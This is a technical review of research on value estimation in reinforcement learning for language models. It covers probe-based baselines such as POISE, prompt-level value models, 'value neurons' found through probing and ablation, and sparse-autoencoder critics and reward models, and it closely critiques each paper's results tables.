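The second and third inputs come from a finished answer, and an answer's activations partly indicate whether it is correct. A baseline computed from them would tend to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so subtracting it would remove some of the signal. POISE avoids this by sampling two answers to each prompt and computing each answer's baseline from the other's activations. The answers are independent, so the average update stays correct, as in RLOO.

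In training, too, the probe reads the activations from one answer and learns to predict the reward of the other. It therefore has to learn how likely the policy is to solve the prompt, rather than whether the answer it reads is correct. For each batch, Choi and colleagues compute the baselines first, then refit the probe on the new answers and recent earlier ones.

An imperfect probe can be a useful baseline. For a prompt with a 50% chance of success, the mean squared advantage is 0.25 with the exact value and 0.50 with RLOO and two answers. A probe with a typical error of 0.2 gives 0.25 + 0.2² = 0.29, about the same as RLOO with eight answers. POISE can therefore cover four times as many prompts as eight-answer RLOO with the same total number of answers. In a separate experiment with fixed baselines, Choi and colleagues found that sampling more prompts with fewer answers each reduced the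 noise in the updates, especially when the prompts came from several domains.

### The probe against a full critic

Choi and colleagues compared the probe with critics as large as the policy, training both on 4,096 examples. On new prompts, they measured the correlation between each method's predictions and the average reward of eight answers to each prompt. Each cell of the table gives the critic's correlation first and the probe's second.

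| Task (dataset) | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (DAPO-Math) | 0.68 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.44 / 0.78 | 0.50 / 0.66 |
| Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.59 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.81 |
| Coding | 0.06 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.58 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.62 |
| Tool calling | 0.44 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.84 |
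| Following instructions | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.34 / 0.67 |

The probe had a higher correlation than the critic in 18 of 20 cases and a lower average error in 16. However, the critic received only the prompt, while the probe also received activations from a finished answer.

This extra input explains much of the probe's advantage. In a separate math test with Qwen3-4B, the full probe reached a correlation of about 0.83. With only the hidden states from the prompt, it reached 0.57, below the critic's 0.68 in the table. Hidden states from the reasoning alone gave 0.82, and entropy alone gave 0.78. The policy's uncertainty while writing one answer therefore predicts its chance of success on the next attempt better than its activations before it starts writing. Answer length gave only 0.49, so the probe isn't just detecting long answers.

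The small training set probably also favoured the probe, because fitting a few thousand weights needs less data than adapting billions. A fairer test would give the critic the same finished answer, as πPPO does when it shows its critic other answers to the prompt.

Some of the probe's remaining error may come from noise in the measured success rates. In the mathematics test, its predictions differed from those rates by about 0.12 on average. Each rate was an average of eight answers, so even a perfect prediction would be off by 0.14 on average for prompts that the policy solves half the time.

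### Training with the probe

For their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. All methods used the same number of answers per update. The table shows average scores over 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.2 | 34.8 |
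| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO with a full critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE beat DAPO by 1.4 and 2.0 points. It beat RLOO by 1.7 and 1.6 points, which is a cleaner comparison because the two methods differ only in the baseline. POISE also did best when Choi and colleagues trained on instruction following, which the main training set did not include.

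POISE's lead over PPO is less convincing. For Qwen3-4B, it comes entirely from the two logic benchmarks, on which POISE averaged 22.3 and PPO 13.5. On the other 15 benchmarks, PPO was ahead by about 0.2 points. In a separate run on mathematics alone, POISE scored 50.1% and PPO 49.3%. These results suggest that the probe did about as well as a full critic. That is still notable, because a 4-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer need 64 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, while the probe uses activations from a pass that training already requires.

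In the same mathematics setting, the score fell from 50.1% to 40.7% when the probe computed each answer's baseline from that answer itself instead of a second one. A version that used only the prompt's hidden states, and so needed just one answer per prompt, scored 47.5%.

### Prompt-level values and step-level credit

POISE uses one baseline for a whole answer, so every token gets the same advantage. This baseline estimates the prompt's difficulty better than the group average does, and difficulty is also what token-level critics predict best. The tests above measure only how well the probe predicts each prompt's difficulty, so they don't show that a mistake can be detected from the hidden states when the policy makes it.

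The comparison with PPO supports the same conclusion. PPO's critic gave a separate value to every prefix, and with $\lambda = 1$ a good critic would have removed more noise than any single value per answer can. The critic did no better than the probe, so it seems that its predictions within answers helped little or that their errors cancelled the benefit.

A probe could in principle supply values for individual steps without needing a second answer. The hidden state just before a token depends only on the text so far, so a prediction from it is a valid baseline for that token. The probe would be difficult to train because, with only a final reward, every position in an answer would have the same target, as with an ordinary critic. Choi and colleagues leave token-level credit to future work. The natural test would compare changes in such a probe's predictions with the success rates of repeated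 continuations.

### Value before the first token

Predicting success on a prompt doesn't require access to the policy's activations either. *$V_0$* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a value model that receives 256 earlier prompts, each marked as solved or failed by the policy, and predicts the chance of success on a new prompt before the policy writes anything. A small language model turns the prompts into vectors, and a trained adapter reduces each vector to a short list of features. TabPFN, a network designed to make predictions from small tables of data, then compares the new prompt with the old ones. When the policy changes, $V_0$ needs new solved-or-failed results but no further training.

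Zhang and colleagues tested it on saved versions of three policies from GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a prompt the policy usually solves gets a higher prediction than one it usually fails. Random predictions would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Policy | Ordinary value model, familiar prompts | $V_0$, familiar prompts | Ordinary value model, new prompts | $V_0$, new prompts |
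|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

Both models did much worse on prompts that had not appeared earlier in their training. The ordinary model fell nearly to chance, apparently because it had memorized which prompts were hard. The critic that Choi and colleagues trained for Qwen3-4B generalized better, reaching a correlation of 0.68 on new problems from a version of the same dataset. The ordinary model here was likely to overfit because it trained on only a few hundred prompts at a time, with five passes over each set.

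$V_0$ was better at comparing policies. Given a new prompt and two versions of a policy, it was right 80% to 90% of the time about which would do better. However, a model could do well on this test by picking whichever version solved more of the 256 earlier prompts, without using the new prompt.

One use for such predictions is deciding how many answers to sample. Because GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical rewards, Zhang and colleagues estimate the usefulness of $B$ answers to a prompt with success rate $p$ as

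$$B(1-p)\left[1-(1-p)^{B-1}\right]$$

For eight answers, this is highest when $p$ is about 0.25. Dividing the answers among prompts this way improved accuracy on OlympiadBench by about 2% over the same kind of allocation without $V_0$. The predictions can also help choose the cheapest model that is likely to answer a user's request correctly.

A follow-up, *$V_{0.5}$* (2026), uses $V_0$'s prediction as part of the baseline during training. Its updates were smaller and steadier than GRPO's, as they should be with a less noisy baseline, but small updates alone don't show that the predictions are accurate.

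### The critic as a measure of confidence

A trained critic would add little after training if the policy's own signals already gave a good value estimate. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) tested a case in which the critic does add something. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal or the price of a household appliance. They kept the critic after PPO and used its value as a confidence score for each estimate.

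This works because the reward depends on the size of the error. In one version, an error of $\xi$ earns a reward proportional to

$$e^{-\xi^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

With $\sigma = 10$, an error of 7.5 grams gives 75% of the maximum reward and an error of 30 grams gives about 1%. A critic that predicts this reward also predicts how accurate the policy's estimate will be.

Dhaliwal and colleagues measured how well each confidence score ranks estimates by their error. They removed the least confident estimates first and compared the error of the remaining estimates with the error under the best possible order of removal. The critic ranked estimates better than the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the policy's entropy or the policy's stated confidence, and it also did so on unfamiliar kinds of text and products. Models fine-tuned on worked examples made smaller errors than the PPO models, but none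 of the available scores reliably indicated which of the fine-tuned models' estimates to trust.

Entropy alone predicted success well in Choi and colleagues' mathematics test, where a trained probe converted it into a success rate. Here the scores based on entropy and token probabilities had no such training, which may partly explain why they did worse. A probe on the policy's hidden states would come closer to matching the critic.

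The ranking test also doesn't establish strict calibration, because a score could put every estimate in the right order and still be too high throughout. Even an exact value doesn't determine how the errors are distributed. A confidence of 0.5 could mean that the policy is always wrong by about 12 grams, or that half its estimates are exact and the other half far off.

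## What inside a network carries the value signal?

A small probe can predict a language model's success from about 1% of the numbers in one of its hidden states, and setting those numbers to zero ruins the model's mathematical reasoning. This doesn't show that the model has a dedicated value signal, because the same numbers may matter for computation in general and the probe may mostly detect how hard a question is. The evidence on value signals in the policy also comes mainly from mathematics. Much less is known about trained heads. Researchers have followed one critic's predictions over the course of answers and labelled the features behind a reward model's scores, but neither kind of study explains how a token-level critic reaches its predictions.

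### Value neurons

POISE predicts success from whole hidden states, so it doesn't show which parts of them carry the information. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) tries to identify those parts. A hidden state is a list of several thousand numbers that passes from layer to layer, and the paper calls each position in the list a *neuron*.

Their value probe is a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. It reads one layer's hidden state at each token and outputs a predicted value. They train it by *temporal-difference learning*, a form of bootstrapping in which each prediction should match the next one and the last prediction should match the reward. With $V$ for the probe's prediction, the loss is

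$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})\right)^2 + \left(R - V(s_T)\right)^2\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is 0.99999 and makes almost no difference.

Xu and colleagues then rank the coordinates by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe's hidden layer, and remove the lowest-ranked ones. They measure the AUC of the probe's predictions at the end of the prompt. With Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, the AUC on GSM8K and MATH500 hardly fell as they pruned inputs from layers 2 to 4. They call the remaining coordinates *value neurons* and say they make up less than 1% of the total, although the strictest pruning ratio they list keeps exactly 1%. They found the same pattern in Llama, Phi and smaller Qwen models, and on coding and instruction-following tasks.

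Xu and colleagues give two theoretical arguments for expecting a few coordinates to carry the value signal. The first is that the chance of success is a single number, so a few coordinates could in principle hold it. Because a network can also store a single number as a weighted sum over all its coordinates, they add the superposition hypothesis, according to which frequent and important features tend to have their own sparse representations. They present both arguments as motivation rather than proof.

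The pruning curves show that 1% of the coordinates is enough, but the other 99% may contain the same information. A probe retrained on a random 1% would be a useful comparison. If it did nearly as well, the information would be spread widely through the hidden state.

### Difficulty at the prompt

A probe that uses only the prompt can predict success well just by recognizing hard questions. Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons with other predictors of success. The table shows the AUC results, averaged over four models.

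| Predictor | MATH500 | ARC (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Linear probe on the whole hidden state | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Length of the question | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Probability of the most likely first token | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Question length predicts almost as well as the value neurons on MATH500, and better than them on both benchmarks for the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The 80/20 split leaves only 100 MATH500 problems for evaluation. If a quarter of the answers fail, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.06, twice the average gap between the two predictors. The value neurons' scores also come from the best pruning ratio for each case, which inflates them slightly. However, a probe trained on MATH500 with Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.69 on GSM8K, against 0.66 for question length, so it learned something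 that transfers to another set of problems.

Xu and colleagues chose temporal-difference learning partly because direct regression on the final reward could rely on fixed properties of the question. But their loss doesn't distinguish a perfect value function from a probe that reflects only the prompt's difficulty. For a prompt with success probability $p$, a probe that outputs $p$ at every token has no error until the end, where its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. A perfect value function's successive changes are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the reward, which is also $p(1-p)$.

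A probe whose output reflects only part of each change in value can even have a lower loss than either. Suppose $p = 0.5$ and the first token settles the outcome. Exact values jump from 0.5 to 1 or 0, which gives a squared error of 0.25. If the probe moves only halfway and makes up the rest at the end, it has two squared errors of 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. This applies if training adjusts both predictions in each difference. If training treats the later prediction as a fixed target, as temporal-difference learning programs usually do, the exact values are the solution.

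On Minerva Math, another mathematics set, the AUC at the end of a finished answer was mostly above 0.8. This doesn't show whether the value neurons track progress while the answer is being written, because the finished answer already contains its result and the AUC still pools different questions.

### Dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues also probed for changes in value. They split each answer into paragraphs, estimated the value at every boundary by Monte Carlo, and took the difference between neighbouring estimates. They call the coordinates that best predict these differences *dopamine neurons*, because dopamine cells in animal brains respond to the gap between expected and actual reward. They intend the name as an analogy and claim no biological correspondence.

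This probe has only 32 hidden units. Its input is each coordinate's average activation over the paragraph, standardized by that coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the whole answer. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs where the measured chance of success changed by more than 0.3. The correlation between predicted and measured changes again stayed nearly constant under pruning.

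The rank correlation is modest, averaging 0.28 over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was 0.15 when the filter kept all changes above 0.1, and 0.19 when it kept only those above 0.4. The filter leaves mostly large rises and large falls, so the direction of a change largely determines its rank. If rises and falls are equally common, a predictor that has no information about the size of a change but gets its direction right 66% of the time would also score 0.28. An accuracy of 66% is better than the near-chance accuracy of PPO critics in the TPPO experiments, but those tests included small changes, which are much harder to predict.

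Another problem is that the inputs are scaled using each coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the whole answer, so the probe's input for an early paragraph contains some information about how the answer continues. A fair test would compute both statistics from only the text written so far.

Xu and colleagues use coordinate 1517 in layer 5 as an example of a dopamine neuron. It peaked when the model found a decisive step in two answers that unexpectedly succeeded, and dropped at the error in two that unexpectedly failed. The same coordinate was among the top 50 in its layer on both MATH500 and Minerva Math, which suggests that the selection isn't entirely random. Four chosen answers can't show how often the coordinate peaks or drops when nothing important has happened.

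Using the dopamine probe to guide search is a more practical test. At each paragraph boundary, the model writes four candidates, and the search keeps the one the probe scores highest. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token every time | 67.0% | 47.3% | 61.3% |
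| Random choice among candidates | 74.8% | 46.3% | 66.1% |
| Majority vote | 76.0% | 54.2% | 65.0% |
| Model's own estimate that a candidate is correct | 76.0% | 47.2% | 67.3% |
| Dopamine probe | 82.7% | 54.6% | 72.3% |

The probe did best with all three models, though with Llama it beat majority voting by only 0.4 points. Two of the baseline results are surprising. Choosing a sample at random, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling, beat greedy decoding by 7.8 points with the 14B model. Majority voting did slightly worse on average than a single sample, though it usually does better. A probe trained on MATH500 also worked on GSM8K, where Llama's accuracy was 94.4% with the probe and 90.7% with random choice.

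These results suggest that the probe can help choose a paragraph. They are weaker evidence about sparsity, because the search uses the probe's output on the best layer and doesn't test whether a small set of coordinates would guide the search equally well.

### Removing the value neurons

To test whether the model needs its value neurons, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo and measured accuracy on MATH500, where the unmodified model scored 75.2%. They repeated the test with random coordinates and with coordinates selected by a probe trained to predict the next token, by the largest weights in a layer's output, and by Wanda, a pruning method that uses both weights and activations.

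| Layer | Value neurons | Random | Next-token probe | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The value neurons clearly matter, but it is harder to tell whether they matter because they carry value. A model doesn't obviously need to know its chance of success to solve a problem, and an accuracy of 1.2% looks more like a general breakdown than the loss of a confidence estimate.

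Random coordinates are also a weak control. Suppose ten coordinates are critical to everything the layer does. A random 1% sample would miss all ten about 90% of the time, while a probe might select several because they carry information about many things.

The next-token probe is a better control because it has the same architecture and selection procedure as the value probe. Its top coordinates had almost no overlap with the value neurons, so the procedure doesn't pick the same prominent coordinates regardless of what the probe is trained to predict. But removing the next-token probe's top coordinates did no harm, even though the model itself predicts the next token. A large probe weight is therefore an unreliable sign that the model uses that coordinate.

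Xu and colleagues next checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning. They removed the value neurons from layer 2 and also tested the model on GSM8K, ARC and two sets of factual questions, PopQA and EntityQuestions.

| Model | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 42.6% | 27.2% |
| Value neurons removed | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% | 46.2% | 24.2% |

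Factual recall barely changed, but factual answers can be only a few words long, while a mathematical solution may take hundreds of tokens. If the damage gives each token a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, 99% of ten-token answers stay correct but only 61% of 500-token answers do. Reasoning would then suffer most even if the damage were general. Layer 2 is also where removing value neurons reduced MATH500 accuracy the least. In layer 5, where accuracy fell almost to zero, factual recall might have fallen sharply too.

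They also report that removing value neurons from earlier layers disrupts dopamine neurons in later ones. In this experiment they removed 20% of the coordinates rather than 1%, and showed the effect only on coordinate 1517. Removing the value neurons moved its peaks and troughs, while removing a random 20% left them mostly in place. But if the removal damages the whole computation, many unrelated coordinates would change too.

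### Other explanations and how to test them

Xu and colleagues describe their interventions as preliminary and name two confounds: the probe may select different coordinates when trained on different rollouts, and the selected coordinates may overlap with those with unusually large activations. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't give its results.

The value neurons of the base model Qwen-2.5-7B partly overlap with those of two versions trained by reinforcement learning. At the 1% level, the base model shared about 44% of its value neurons with one version and 45% with the other, and the two trained versions shared 38%, compared with 1% expected by chance. Some of these neurons therefore seem to matter before reinforcement learning begins, but more than half of each set differs from model to model. This comparison doesn't measure how much the set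 changes when only the rollouts change.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes diagnostics for a similar case, in which a probe selects neurons that seem to indicate false statements. One is to check how strongly the selected neurons correlate with neurons outside the set. If more than about 30% of them have a correlation above 0.7 with an outside neuron, the selection may be one of many that would work. Another is to retrain the probe with a penalty that spreads weight over correlated inputs. If the old and new selections overlap by less than 50%, that is a warning sign. Both tests would be easy to run on value neurons.

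Xu and colleagues also removed coordinates chosen by four methods from research on outliers in language models. MATH500 accuracy fell by at most 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 when they removed the value neurons. This makes large activations a less likely explanation for the value neurons' effect, but the comparison again covered only layer 2. In layer 3, removing the coordinates selected by Wanda, which partly reflects activation size, lowered accuracy by 27 points.

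The coordinates may also not be meaningful units. Rotating the hidden state of a model like Qwen, and adjusting all the weights that read and write it to match, would leave the outputs exactly the same but put the value information along different coordinates. In practice, training does make some coordinates special, for instance by giving them very large activations, which could confound the result.

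Even if a probe finds real information about success, the model may not use it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of hallucinations, used probes to detect errors from the activations of seven models, but shifting the activations by up to three standard deviations in either direction corrected none of the errors. This could mean that the models didn't use the information the probes detected, or that this way of changing activations was too crude.

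The measured effect of an ablation can depend heavily on how the component is removed. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) removed each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in two ways: before the layer's output projection and after it. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057. The paper recommends choosing components on one set of data, testing them on another, and comparing the effect with matched controls. Setting a value neuron to zero may itself be a drastic change if its usual activation is far from zero, so replacing the activation with its average would be gentler.

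The table lists a control for each alternative explanation.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would favour a value signal |
|---|---|---|
| The selection is unstable | Retrain the probe on new rollouts | Mostly the same coordinates appear |
| The coordinates matter for any computation | In every layer, remove coordinates with similar activations, and others selected by a probe trained on shuffled rewards | These removals do much less harm |
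| Only long answers suffer | Test long texts that need no mathematics, and mathematics with very short answers | Long texts survive and short mathematics suffers |
| The probe detects only difficulty | Compare unfinished answers to the same prompt with Monte Carlo values | Activations follow the differences |
| The coordinates are arbitrary | Look for the signal along other directions in the hidden state | No other small set of directions does as well |
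| The model doesn't use the information | Swap the activations between two prefixes of one problem with different values | The model's stated confidence or its tendency to start again changes accordingly |

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding more meaningful units than coordinates. It's a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. In a common version, the features and the reconstructed hidden state are

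$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\right), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

where $x$ is the hidden state and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest entries. The autoencoder trains to make $\hat x$ close to $x$. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognizable idea, though many features have mixed or misleading labels.

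In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Llama 3 70B while it solved reinforcement learning tasks given in its prompt. The values in these tasks concern the choices described in the prompt, not the model's chance of answering a question correctly.

### The critic in Control Reinforcement Learning

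Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, used sparse autoencoders with a critic trained by PPO. Rather than choosing tokens, their policy, a small network, selects one feature at each token and amplifies it in a frozen language model by adding the feature's direction to the hidden state. The critic is another small network, which reads the hidden state of the same layer and predicts the final reward if the policy continues to steer the model.

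Cho and colleagues trained a separate policy and critic for each task, using Gemma 2 2B for the main experiments. They then divided the answers into four groups: those that were right with and without steering, those that were wrong either way, those that steering corrected, and those that it made wrong. For each group, they plotted the critic's average prediction as the answer progressed.

- On GSM8K, predictions rose along the answer. They rose faster for correct answers, which began to separate from wrong ones after about 200 tokens. For answers that steering corrected, the rise came at about 400 tokens.
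- On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for which the model earns a reward by refusing, the critic separated successes from failures throughout, but the gap hardly changed along the answer.
- On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model earns a reward by not refusing. Here the order was inverted, with higher predictions for failures than for successes. The slopes still favoured the successes.

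The advantage in these runs was the reward minus the critic's prediction, so the inverted values on XSTest would have added noise but no bias to the policy's updates. Cho and colleagues link the inversion to the fact that the right response depends on context. Another possible cause is that the critic was trained on too few failures, since the model succeeded on 86% of the requests before steering.

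In the GSM8K curves, the groups start together, whereas a critic that tracked only each problem's difficulty would separate them from the first token. However, the curves average over different problems and answers of different lengths, so the later parts reflect only the longer answers. Cho and colleagues also tested the model without randomness in the choice of features or tokens. In that setting, every state leads to one fixed outcome, so an exact critic would predict success or failure from the start. The rise in estimated value therefore shows the critic's predictions improving while the actual chance of success stays the same.

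Cho and colleagues infer from the curves that the policy limits performance on HarmBench, while the critic limits it on XSTest and MMLU. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the critic gave nearly the same values to corrected and spoiled answers. In support of this diagnosis, making the policy select more varied features improved HarmBench by 4.2 points but gave no consistent benefit on the other two tasks. The matching experiment would test a better critic on XSTest and MMLU. The MMLU diagnosis is also uncertain because most of the gain there came from making the model output a valid answer letter. When Cho and colleagues allowed only valid letters, steering added just 0.36 points.

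This analysis tracks the critic's output but doesn't explain it. The labelled features describe what the policy did to the language model, and the critic reads the hidden state without dividing it into features.

### A reward model with readable features

SARM, the sparse autoencoder-enhanced reward model, does connect a scalar output to labelled features. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, first trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the features would reflect whole sentences. They then removed all later layers of the model and attached a linear head to the features. The score of an answer is

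$$r = \sum_i w_i\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the answer's last token and $w_i$ is its learned weight. They trained the head and the remaining language-model layers on human preferences, with the autoencoder frozen. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active at once, so one can list every contribution to a score.

GPT-4o labelled each feature based on the passages that activated it. A feature labelled as calculations and programming had a positive weight, as did one for ethical considerations. Features for offensive language and for harmful advice had negative weights. The labels are only approximate. For example, one of the three passages given for the ethics feature is a polite offer to answer further questions.

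Zhang and colleagues also changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers, which they take as evidence of causal control. But in a linear head, changing $w_i$ by any amount must change the score by that amount times $z_i$, so the experiment mainly shows which answers activate the feature. The experiment is still useful because it shows that one can adjust a particular preference without retraining the model.

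The readable design didn't reduce accuracy. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter reward model trained on similar data scored 71.8. Replacing SARM's pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialized layer lowered its score to 68.4.

### From a reward model to a critic

SARM's output layer is called a value head, but SARM scores finished answers, as any reward model does. A critic's target also depends on the policy, so a critic may need different features. A feature for harmful advice can be enough for a reward model to penalize a harmful answer, but a critic for mathematics might need a feature for the kind of algebra that its policy often gets wrong.

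The same design could nevertheless make a critic easier to inspect. If a critic's prediction were a weighted sum of features, every predicted change would split exactly into contributions from individual features:

$$\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t) = \sum_i w_i\left[z_i(s_{t+1}) - z_i(s_t)\right]$$

Researchers could apply this to the false claim about $\sin^2 x = 0$, where an ordinary critic wrongly predicted a small rise. If a feature for confidently stated conclusions caused the rise, that would support the suggestion that critics react to how a text presents its progress. GenAC's critic writes out its reasoning, but that text may not show what determines the score.

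Researchers would have to train the head on the policy's own unfinished answers, using features from every token instead of only the last. Comparing its predictions with an ordinary critic's would show whether the two make the same mistakes. Researchers could then remove the features that seem to cause those mistakes and use Monte Carlo values to check whether the predictions improve.
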